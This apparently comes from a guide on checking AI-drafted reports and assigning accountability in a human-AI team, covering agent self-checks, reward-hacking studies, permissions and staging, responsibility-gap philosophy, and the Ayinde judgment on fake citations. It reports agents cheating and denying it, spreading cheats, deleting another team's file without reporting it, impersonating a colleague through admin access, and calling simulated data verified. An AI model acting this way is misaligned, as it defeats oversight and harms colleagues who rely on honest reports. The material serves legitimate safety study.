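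The game allowed only two answers, so copies that were wrong always agreed. But copies that misread a contract might give different years, which would alert the analyst. A team can therefore use disagreement between copies as a warning, but it shouldn't treat three matching answers as three separate confirmations.

People share errors too. Beaumaster and Schrater found that forecasters who could see their teammates' forecasts were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters from different teams. Two analysts checking the same contract should write down their answers before they compare them.

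### Agents that check their own work

An agent checking its own work shares the most with the drafting model, but it can still gather new evidence by running a test or opening a file. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. For each run, they found when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that point and ran the official test. They could then compare the result of the agent's own check with the correct verdict.

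The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs. They detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of the ones they detected, or about 30% of all wrong solutions. Their work after the first solution still raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 25.4 percentage points.

When an agent reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but when it reported no error, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time. The second figure is low partly because about two-thirds of the first solutions were wrong, as the other rates imply.

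The same check would give very different results on the client team's claims, 98% of which are right. It would flag about 25 of the 40 wrong claims but also about 190 of the 1,960 right ones, so only about one warning in nine would point to a real error. Nearly all the claims that passed would be right, mainly because nearly all the claims were right to begin with. The team should therefore compare checks by their detection rates and numbers of false alarms, and give little weight to the share of passed claims that are right.

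### Contradicting evidence that agents ignored

Agents can fail to act on evidence of an error even after they have received it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on answering questions. In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared in the record before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

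The errors typically began about a fifth of the way through a run, so most of the later work could build on them. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents tended to change their next step while keeping the belief that caused the problem. In the client team, an agent might recalculate a valuation three times because it looks too high, but use 2031 every time.

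Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have caught each error. An independent reviewer that read the unused evidence could have done so in 74% of runs, a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67%, and rechecking beliefs against the actual files or websites in 43%. These figures are informed guesses, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

The evidence has other weaknesses. A Claude model labelled the runs, and no person checked a sample of its labels. The study also included only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents notice contradicting evidence and recover.

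### A model reviewer that stopped looking

An independent reviewer helps only if it looks at the evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this on a task much like the client team's. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs containing nine figures from three companies' accounts, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the original accounts one line at a time.

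Under the reviewer's instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each escaped error as ten hours. Checking all nine lines would take 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% (27 ÷ 600) of drafts contained an error. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, its behaviour followed this arithmetic closely. At 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in about half of them, and from 10% upward it checked every line in all of them.

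When Lijo told the reviewing model that 3% of drafts had errors, although the true rate was 30%, the model made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the model knew the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% rate unverified but checked nothing.

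In 20 reviews from the tests with a 30% error rate, the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, and it corrected the figure every time. The client team could therefore have a program fetch the source for every important claim and give it to the reviewing model, instead of letting the model decide whether to look. The team could also leave the drafting model's past error rate out of the instructions.

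Lijo's mathematical model gives another reason to make lookups quick. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 ÷ (600 − 10)). Above that level, a reviewer who minimises total time lets errors through at the same 0.85% rate however good the drafting model is, because the reviewer checks better drafts less. Reducing the time needed to find an error lowers that rate.

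The experiment used one reviewer model, planted errors and costs written into the instructions, so other reviewers may behave differently. A second model can also waste money. In the experiment's comparison without planted errors, drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as using Sonnet alone, and neither method let an error through.

### An audit of errors at an X-ray beamline

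In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) followed errors through real work shared by a scientist and several agents. The scientist was mapping how microscopic rods pack together in a thin film, using a beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a station where an intense X-ray beam strikes a sample.

The scientist gave objectives to a lead agent, which passed tasks to four specialist agents. One operated the instrument, one analysed the data, one chose where to measure next, and one produced reports and live plots. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and used established scientific software for calculations. Over three sessions, the team worked for more than 50 active hours. One scientist set up each experiment in about two hours. Previously, setting up a basic experiment took about six hours, and the work typically needed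 three experts.

Luthra and colleagues kept every message. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then identified which participant had introduced each corrected error, which had caught it and which had reported fixing it. The three sessions contained 392 corrections.

| Participant | Errors introduced | Errors caught | Fixes reported separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 (5%) | 57 (15%) | 1 |
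| Lead agent | 190 (48%) | 176 (45%) | 74 |
| Four specialist agents | 145 (37%) | 159 (41%) | 70 |
| Not identified | 36 (9%) | 0 | 0 |

Most of the other corrections needed only a corrected statement or included the fix in the same message. Of the errors caught in each session, the scientist caught between 9% and 20%. The scientist introduced a small share of the errors, but this doesn't show greater accuracy, because the scientist also wrote less than 1% of the text.

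The scientist and the agents tended to catch different errors. The agents caught slips such as a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. The scientist caught errors visible in the results, such as measurements drifting toward the wrong kind of structure. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants.

The lead agent confirmed that the system's settings allowed measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, but this check missed an error in the program that chose the points, which wasn't applying the setting. The scientist then noticed in a live plot that the measured points still lay on a grid with 0.05 mm spacing. After the scientist pointed this out, the agent responsible for choosing the points corrected the program.

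The client team can make the same mistake by reading its agent's instructions to confirm that the agent uses only signed contracts. A better test is to put an unsigned contract with a different date in the folder and check whether that date appears in the draft.

The audit covers one scientist, one beamline and one set of agents, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. It also counts only errors that someone caught, so it can't show what share of all errors were caught. Its labels are uncertain too, as two GPT models confirmed 79% to 94% of the histories they rechecked, and a human annotator confirmed 62% to 86% of a smaller sample.

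### Why a report of completed work is weak evidence

The lead agent's confirmation was an honest mistake, because the setting did read 0.01 mm. Agents also sometimes pass a check through a shortcut that defeats its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent told to cite a source for every claim might cite a real page that doesn't support the claim, and a program that only looks for citations would pass the draft.

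The security company Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

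These rates depend on the scenarios Gray Swan chose, so a rate of 0.8% does not mean that 0.8% of client reports would contain a shortcut. The differences between models are still large enough to matter when a team chooses one.

Asking the agent whether it cheated may not help. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Forbidding cheating helps only partly. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), stricter instructions reduced the cheating rate across 22 models on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased cheating in four of them.

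Cheating can also spread when agents see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with programming tasks that each had one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions told agents to report the problem rather than write code just to pass. Only 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. Other agents could open a record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

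Cheating still spread when a model reviewed the code and rejected the cheats. The model approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it also cheated. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% if it was labelled as accepted.

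Most of Vaid's experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and began with a planted cheat. Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. The client team could do this by keeping some of its checks out of the agents' instructions. It could also remove rejected drafts from shared folders, although Vaid has not tested whether that helps.

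A completion message can come from software that did none of the work. Wang and colleagues examined a public collection of failed runs, including 58 by one system. A content filter stopped the lead agent in 26 of the 58, and in 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

The team should ask for evidence it can check without relying on the agent's word. If an agent reports that it has verified all 50 claims, the file system's log can show whether the agent opened the source contracts. The analyst still needs to compare a few claims with those contracts, because the agent may have opened them without understanding them.

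### Permissions, staging, backups and delays

When an error gets past every check, the damage depends partly on what the agent had permission to do. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated company in which an agent was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent had logged in to the company's chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. With an ordinary account, it could still have asked the wrong person, but it presumably couldn't have edited the user directory.

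Similar problems happen outside simulations. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, 622 of which involve destructive actions. A model rated 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that worked properly, so the collection can't show how often such harm occurs.

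The client team can give its agent read-only access to the source files, permission to write in one drafts folder, and access to one client's files at a time. The software has to enforce these limits because an agent might not follow instructions. At the beamline, motor limits guarded against unsafe movements regardless of what the agents requested, and the scientist could cut off the agents by closing the program that connected them to the instrument.

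Staging means keeping an agent's changes somewhere they have no effect until a person or a program releases them. For example, an agent can edit a copy of a report, and a program can then list every difference from the original. If an analyst asked for one new date and the list shows changes in 14 paragraphs, the analyst can discard the copy, and the original is still intact. Emails can wait in an outbox in the same way.

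Backups let the team recover a file after a bad change, provided the agent can't delete them and someone has practised restoring one. They don't fix the cause of the change. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same error again.

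Restoring an agent can also cause new harm. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a restored agent may repeat an action it had already completed, such as a payment. The client team should keep a separate list of what the agent has sent, and have a program check the list before the restored agent sends anything.

A delay before release is useful only if someone or something checks the work in the meantime. Suppose an agent prepares 500 emails a month and addresses one in 250 to the wrong client. That makes two misdirected emails a month, or 24 a year, and all of them still go out after a 30-minute delay if nothing checks them. If a program compares each recipient with the client's contact list during the delay and stops 90% of the misdirected emails, about two a year go out.

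All of these limits slow the work, and too many requests for permission can cause approval fatigue. Luthra and colleagues noticed that the agent operating the instrument asked for permission even to make a small change to a sample's name. The team can avoid this by requiring approval only for actions it can't reverse.

Permissions and backups do little about a wrong date in a report that the partner meant to send. But the team can leave some time between the report's release and the client's decision. For example, it can ask the client's lawyers to confirm the main contract dates before the client makes an offer, so they might catch the 2028 end date while it is still easy to correct.

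## Deciding who answers for each step

When the analyst, the partner and the client's lawyers all look at a contract date, the team needs an assignment table, written before the work begins, that names the owner of each step. The table also lists who may stop a step and who handles cases the normal procedure doesn't cover.

### An assignment table for the client report

The client team's table should also include an operations manager, who sets the target of 40 reports a month, and a technology lead, who chose and bought the drafting tool. Both are outside the team, but their decisions affect its errors.

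| Step | Who or what does it | Who checks it | Named owner | Who may stop it | Who handles exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the number of reports and the review time | Operations manager | Partner | Operations manager | Partner | Head of the firm |
| Buy and configure the tool | Technology lead | Analyst, on past reports | Technology lead | Partner | Technology lead, with the vendor |
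| Choose the delegation level | Partner | A colleague, from the test results | Partner | Anyone on the team | Partner |
| Draft the report | Model | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst | Partner |
| Trace claims to their sources | Analyst | A colleague, with seeded errors | Analyst | Anyone on the team | Partner |
| Approve the report | Partner | Analyst, who confirms that it is the checked version | Partner | Analyst | Head of the firm |
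| Email the report | Agent, after approval | A program that compares recipients | Partner | Anyone on the team | Technology lead |

A real table would give people's names instead of job titles, and would name a deputy to cover for each owner who is absent. The model and the agent appear only in the column for who does the work, because they can't be accountable for it.

More people can stop a step than are responsible for it. The partner is responsible for the approved report, but an analyst who notices a missing contract on the day of release can hold it back. It is worth risking an unnecessary delay of a few hours to avoid wrongly releasing a report, which may cost the client £200,000.

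The last column covers cases such as a folder with a signed contract ending in 2028 and an unsigned extension to 2031. The model should leave the date blank and list both documents. If the analyst can't tell which one applies, the partner asks the client. Without a named person to ask, an analyst in a hurry might choose the date that looks more plausible.

### The HAIF framework

In *HAIF*, Bara (2026) proposes a more detailed system for teams that use AI, the Human–AI Integration Framework. Under its first rule, no AI output may leave the team or inform a decision without a named human owner. Bara argues that if a "process" is accountable instead of a person, nobody has enough incentive to keep checking well. The team also keeps a register of every delegated task, which records the owner, the delegation level and the evidence for choosing that level.

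HAIF has four levels, from AI that assists a person to AI that works independently within set limits. The choice of level depends on how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has already done that kind of task. For extracting contract dates, where the AI has a good record, these criteria lead to full human review, much like "draft for review". For judging whether a supplier will renew, they lead to a ban on AI. That seems too strict, since the partner can safely read a model's list of possible reasons and reject the bad ones.

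Raising the level of delegation takes at least three work cycles the first time, five the second and eight the third, but any team member can lower it immediately without approval. This difference makes sense because a team under pressure is more likely to delegate too much than too little. But counting cycles is a poor way to measure evidence. If a team produces ten outputs per cycle and finds no errors in three cycles, the error rate could still be about 10% by the rule of three.

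Bara published HAIF in February 2026 without testing it in a real team. The paper illustrates it with an invented software team of six and describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates. Its figure of about 45 minutes of extra work per cycle is also untested. Bara acknowledges that teams will get around the rules where managers reward speed over correctness. HAIF has no remedy for this, though its assignment table can show who set the pace.

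### When it is fair to hold an owner to account

Putting someone's name in a table doesn't make it fair to blame them for every error in the step. Bara warns that ownership is only for show unless the owner has "time, skill, and authority to reject" the output. Philosophers usually also require knowledge. Matthias holds in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between suitable alternatives.

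These conditions give a practical test. The owner must have been able to discover the error, but need not have known about it. For example, an analyst who never opened the contract could still have found the right date in it. The owner must also have had enough time and skill to find the error, and must have been free to refuse the work or hold it back without being punished.

Suppose the operations manager allows the analyst ten minutes to review a report with 50 claims. That is 12 seconds per claim, when tracing one takes three minutes even with the source beside it. The analyst can trace three claims, or 6% of the report. If the analyst picks them at random and finds 75% of the errors in the claims traced, the chance of catching the wrong contract date is:

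0.06 × 0.75 = 4.5%

It would be unfair to blame the analyst for an error in the other 47 claims. But the analyst chose which three to trace and what to tell the partner about the rest, and should be able to explain why an important contract date wasn't one of the three.

| What happened | What the analyst answers for | What others answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst had two and a half hours and the contract, but didn't open it | Missing the date | Partner: how well the sample of claims was checked before signing |
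| The analyst had ten minutes, traced three claims and reported 47 as unchecked | The choice and quality of the three checks | Partner: releasing unchecked claims. Manager: the time limit |
| The analyst had ten minutes and marked all 50 claims as checked | The false record | Manager: the time limit |
| The analyst searched properly, but nobody had filed a letter that changed the date | Explaining the search | Whoever should have filed the letter |
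| The analyst had enough time but couldn't follow the valuation | Not saying so | Partner: giving the check to someone without the skill |

Blame is hardest to assign when an analyst records a check they didn't do. If the manager punishes analysts who report unchecked claims, the analyst has less freedom to refuse and so deserves less blame. But the partner still lacks the information needed to decide whether to release the report. Adding a "not checked" box to the form makes it easier for analysts to be honest.

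### The manager, the buyer and the vendor

At ten minutes each, 40 reports take less than seven hours to review a month instead of 100. This saves the manager about 93 hours, but the analyst now finds about two of the month's 40 wrong claims instead of 30. If the partner showed the manager these figures, the manager knew about the risk and had both the ability and the authority to set a lower target, and so meets the conditions for accountability better than the analyst does. If nobody did, the partner should explain why not, and the manager should explain why they set the target without asking about review time.

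The technology lead answers for choosing a tool that suits the work. That includes arranging the test on past reports, limiting what the agent can open or send, and finding out whether the vendor gives notice before changing the model. A lead who bought the tool after a demonstration, without letting the analyst try it on real contracts, has little defence if the tool handles amendments badly.

The vendor controls the training, updates and marketing claims, but it can't see which contract is missing from the client's folder. Traditionally, according to Matthias, the manufacturer explains in the operating manual what a machine will do, so a person who uses the machine as instructed accepts responsibility for the results. For example, the user is responsible if a candle burns down a house in ordinary use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

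A language model's manual can't list everything the model might write, so the division of responsibility is less clear. The vendor can still disclose known weaknesses and describe how it tested the model. If the vendor advertises that its tool checks every date against the latest amendment, and the tool doesn't, the vendor should answer for that claim. Whether the vendor also owes compensation depends on the law and the contract.

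### The moral crumple zone

When something goes wrong, people may blame the analyst, who was closest to the error, and overlook the manager, the buyer and the vendor. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

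*No One to Blame* (2026) uses the broader term "accountability displacement" for the ways accountability moves away from those who are responsible. Accountability can also move onto the machine. When an AI system seems human, users may treat it as an agent that made its own decision. They may then conclude that "the AI got the date wrong" and stop there, without asking about the ten minutes.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested whether people hold an employee more or less responsible for a team's mistake when the other team member is an AI system. In four online experiments with a total of 1,801 people, participants read about a team that processed bank loans, made up of either two employees or an employee and an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against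 applicants or lending them more than they could repay, but did not identify which member had caused it. Participants rated the employee's responsibility from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being that employee, and in others they judged someone else.

| Experiment | Participants | Employee judged | Score when paired with AI | Score when paired with a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
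| 1 | 302 | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 | 14.2 |
| 2, minor harm | As above | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4, observer's view | 601 in both versions | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4, own view | As above | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The paper gives two different averages for the AI team in the serious-harm version, so the largest difference may be 13.2 points rather than 14.2. Either way, people consistently held the employee more responsible when the other team member was an AI, even when they were judging themselves.

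Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI has less freedom to decide. In the second experiment, a statistical analysis linked about 5 points of the 12-point average difference to this belief. But participants rated each team member's freedom after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answer.

The experiments do not show that the extra blame was unfair. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an equal split as the right answer because the scenarios gave no reason to suspect either member. But if an AI can't be morally responsible at all, someone could reasonably give the employee a higher score. Participants may also have meant different things by "responsible". In the last three experiments, the slider divided responsibility between the two team members, so participants couldn't assign any to the manager who set the workload or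 the company that built the system. A moral crumple zone is partly a failure to consider such people, which these experiments couldn't measure.

The researchers did not preregister the four studies, that is, publicly fix their hypotheses and analysis in advance, but the similar results across all four make a chance finding less likely. All the scenarios were imaginary and set in a bank. The studies did not test whether real colleagues, who know each other and have a record of the work, would judge the same way.

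Nyilasy and colleagues warn that the effect could lead to scapegoating and burnout. They recommend stating clearly who can override the AI and how to escalate a problem. In the client team, whoever investigates an error could start with the assignment table and ask every owner what they knew and could have changed, before anyone decides whom to blame.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

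An inquiry might find that nobody met the conditions for fair blame. Matthias argues that machines which learn will make this increasingly common. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a result only if they had enough knowledge and control.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the user has that control, because the manufacturer specifies in advance what the machine will do.
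3. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its training and surroundings, and its makers can't read off what it has learned or predict everything it will do.
4. The user often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast, has better information or does a job for which no expert is available.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, neither the maker nor the user has enough control to be responsible.
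6. Society won't give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. In such cases, society must either blame people unjustly or accept that nobody is responsible.

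The client team's work doesn't fit the fourth premise. Matthias considers having an expert verify the machine's output, but rejects this for a cancer-diagnosis system designed for places without experts. The client team has an analyst who can open the contract. If the manager doesn't give the analyst time, a staffing decision causes the lack of control, not the technology. Matthias's argument is stronger for an agent whose actions are reviewed later, since it may take thousands of them before anyone looks.

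The third premise is also weaker than it seems. Matthias says that knowing a machine's error rate doesn't settle who is responsible, because no one can use the rate to predict which action will go wrong. But people often have to guard against a kind of harm even when they can't predict each instance. A partner who knows that 2% of the model's claims are wrong can't foresee the error about 2031, but has a good reason to insist on checks. Unlike the lift, language models also usually stay the same between updates, so a team can test the version it will use.

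### Replies to the argument

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts replies to the responsibility gap into three groups. Some philosophers doubt that the gap exists, some accept it but see little reason for concern, and the rest are concerned.

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* belongs to the first group. It rejects the assumption that technology creates a gap, arguing that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. The practice can include asking people to correct a problem and prevent another, as well as blaming them. The partner can accept a duty to improve the checks on contract dates even if nobody deserves blame for the error. This helps future clients, but a client who has already lost £200,000 may reasonably want more.

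Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci accept that there is a problem but divide it into four gaps in responsibility. A culpability gap exists when nobody can fairly be blamed. A gap in moral accountability exists when people can't explain their conduct to those it affected. A gap in public accountability exists when citizens can't get an explanation from an institution. The fourth, a gap in active responsibility, exists when the people who build or use a system don't know their duties or lack the means or motivation to carry them out.

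The gaps in responsibility need different remedies. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes recording what each agent had authority to do and what it did, so that investigators can later work out what caused a harm. These records are meant to address the gaps in culpability and public accountability. The client team could use similar records to show that the model introduced the wrong date and that nobody opened the contract. But records can't fix the fact that an analyst has only ten minutes. That is a problem of active responsibility, which the team has to solve before the error occurs.

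Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leads to too many responsible people, not too few. In Kiener's view, people must answer for a harm if they helped cause it and already had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. Answering for a harm means explaining and justifying their conduct to those affected. A careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck is not to blame, but he owes the parents an account of what happened, and it would be callous to tell them that the accident had nothing to do with him.

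In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car's software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. The car skids because its owner had fitted tyres with poor grip on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and Kiener concludes that both the engineer and the owner are answerable for it. One person's responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's. However, someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to explain and may be the right person to ask first.

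By the same reasoning, the analyst, the partner, the manager, the technology lead and perhaps the vendor are all answerable for the wrong contract date. The client can use the assignment table to decide whom to ask first, but the others must still explain their part. Kiener's argument doesn't fully answer Matthias, because an explanation is less than blame or compensation. Five people could owe the client an explanation without any of them deserving punishment. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of some accidents through insurance and taxes when nobody is at fault, so the victim can still be compensated.

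### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the responsibility gap into a mathematical result. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility between the people and AI agents in a group:

- Only those who helped cause a result can have a share of the responsibility.
- Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the result.
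- At least one share must be large enough to matter.
- The shares must add up to 100%.

They then consider groups with a feedback loop, in which people and AI agents respond to each other. An agent's autonomy score, from 0 to 1, is the product of two numbers: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If every agent in a loop has a score of at least A, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee certain joint results with a probability above 1 − A. With n members, the shares can then add up to at most n(1 − A). The conditions contradict each other when this total is less than 1, which happens when:

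A > 1 − 1/n

For three members, the limit on the autonomy score is about 0.67. At a score of 0.7, each member can take at most 30% of the responsibility, which leaves 10% that nobody can take. More audits or oversight boards would not help unless they also reduced the agents' autonomy.

The result doesn't apply when work flows only one way, for example from a model to an analyst and then to a partner. If the model revises the draft in response to the analyst's comments, the model and analyst form a loop of two, with a limit of 0.5. The analyst's approval of the final text should keep the model's score low. In the paper's examples, a clinical system scores 0.175 against a limit of 0.67, and a more autonomous trading system scores 0.62. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which they say tests whether their mathematical model is consistent, not whether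 it describes real teams.

Kiener's objection about the pie applies to the requirement that shares add up to 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the contradiction disappears if responsibility needs only a causal link to the group as a whole, and suggest that assigning responsibility to coalitions could also resolve it. If the shares only have to add up to some lower total, the limit rises but remains.

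The foreseeability condition can assign too little responsibility even when no AI is involved. Suppose a partner knows that 2% of contract dates are wrong and signs a report without having anyone check them. The partner could foresee only a 2% chance of a wrong date, so the condition caps the partner's share at 2%, however reckless the decision was. If the analyst and the manager had the same information, the three shares would add up to at most 6%. The proof that a fair division exists below the limit excludes such cases by assuming that the probabilities total at least 100%, which is false for many rare errors.

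The impossibility proof also depends on a doubtful central step, that nobody can be confident about the result if an agent's reasoning is hidden. If an agent has missed 95% of its deadlines, a manager can confidently predict another missed deadline without knowing anything about its reasoning. The paper therefore doesn't establish that accountability becomes impossible above a certain level of autonomy.

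Feedback loops can still make it harder to work out who did what. If the model rewrites a paragraph after the analyst has checked it, the date in the report may no longer be the one the analyst approved. With a list of changes, like the one used in staging, the analyst can see which claims to trace again before the partner signs.

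## What courts, regulators and professional bodies require

The client team can name the partner as the owner of a report, but a court or regulator will decide for itself who is accountable if the report is wrong. So far, courts and regulators have mostly applied duties that predate language models, and these fall more often on the people and organisations that use a model than on its developer.

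| Who answers | For what | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The professional who signs | Checking AI research before relying on it | England and Wales, and similarly the United States |
| The supervisor | Work that others do under their supervision | England and Wales |
| The firm | Having an effective system of supervision | England and Wales |
| An organisation with a chatbot on its website | Taking reasonable care that the answers are accurate | British Columbia, Canada |
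| An organisation that uses a high-risk AI system | Assigning capable people to oversee it | European Union, from December 2027 |
| The vendor | Mainly what its contract promises | Depends on the contract and local law |

The rules for solicitors in England and Wales are a useful example because both the courts and the solicitors' regulator have dealt with AI errors. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of wrongdoing involving AI between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. The rules cover the same division of work between a model, a junior and a partner as in a consultancy, though they don't bind consultancies.

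### The Ayinde judgment

The leading English judgment is the High Court's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which covers two cases the court heard together. In the first, a homeless man challenged a council's failure to provide temporary housing. His barrister, who was still in training, signed a legal argument that cited five nonexistent cases. One of them had the citation number of a real dispute about a charity's business rates.

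The council's solicitor wrote twice to say that the cases could not be found. The barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the supervising solicitor approved it after changing "I" to "we". The barrister denied using AI for the research. In the court's view, either the barrister had deliberately included fake citations or the denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court, an offence of interfering with justice.

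The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank. The claimant's side cited 45 authorities, of which 18 did not exist. The claimant had found them with public AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor used them without checking them. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the case.

The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official databases of legislation and judgments, before advising a client or addressing a court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, as they would if a trainee had done the work.

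The SRA later wrote that reliance on AI output would not be "a suitable defence" for putting false citations before a court. That is the regulator's reading of the judgment, since the barrister denied using AI and so never raised the defence. But the bank case shows why it would fail. The solicitor avoided contempt proceedings because the court accepted that he had believed the citations were real. He had still failed to check them, and it made no difference whether they came from a model, a client or a trainee.

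The barrister also argued that the legal points were sound even if the cases were fake, and compared the citations to wrong labels on tins with the right contents. The court replied that this missed the point. It also doubted that telling a model not to answer when unsure, as an earlier tribunal had suggested, would materially reduce the risk of such errors. A team may still find the instruction useful, but it doesn't replace opening the source.

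### Who faced consequences

The court treated the people in the two cases differently, depending on what each had done.

| Person or body | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee barrister | Signed the false citations and gave no coherent explanation | £2,000 in costs and a referral to the regulator |
| Paralegal in the housing case | Passed on questions and followed the supervisor's instructions | Not at fault |
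| Supervising solicitor | Responded inadequately to the council's warning | Referral to the SRA |
| Law centre that employed them | Was responsible, with the barrister, for the false document | £2,000 in costs |
| Solicitor in the bank case | Relied on the client's research | Referral to the SRA |
| Barrister who advised in the bank case | Saw the citations but did not put them before the court | No referral |

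An earlier judge had ordered the two £2,000 payments over the fake cases and the poor response to the council's letters. At that stage, the paralegal appeared to have written the reply to the council. The High Court later saw internal emails showing that the paralegal had not written it and had referred every question to the right person. Records of who decided what can therefore protect junior staff, not only incriminate them.

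The outcomes partly follow the conditions for fair blame. The court chose not to start contempt proceedings partly because the barrister was inexperienced and may have lacked supervision. The law centre was an overstretched charity with a small budget, but the court showed it little leniency for this and said that such pressure could make professional standards even more important. Courts are therefore likely to show more sympathy to an analyst who has too little time to check than to a firm that takes on more work than it can check.

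The court also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure that everyone who provides legal services understands their duties when using AI. It expects to ask in future hearings of this kind whether these leaders have done so.

Penalties depend heavily on what the lawyer knew. A careless lawyer can face a wasted costs order, which makes them pay the costs they caused. Contempt, which carries up to two years in prison, requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. Someone who deliberately deceives a court to interfere with justice can face a life sentence, though the court expects such cases to be extremely rare. Public criticism alone is unlikely to be a sufficient penalty for a lawyer who submits false citations.

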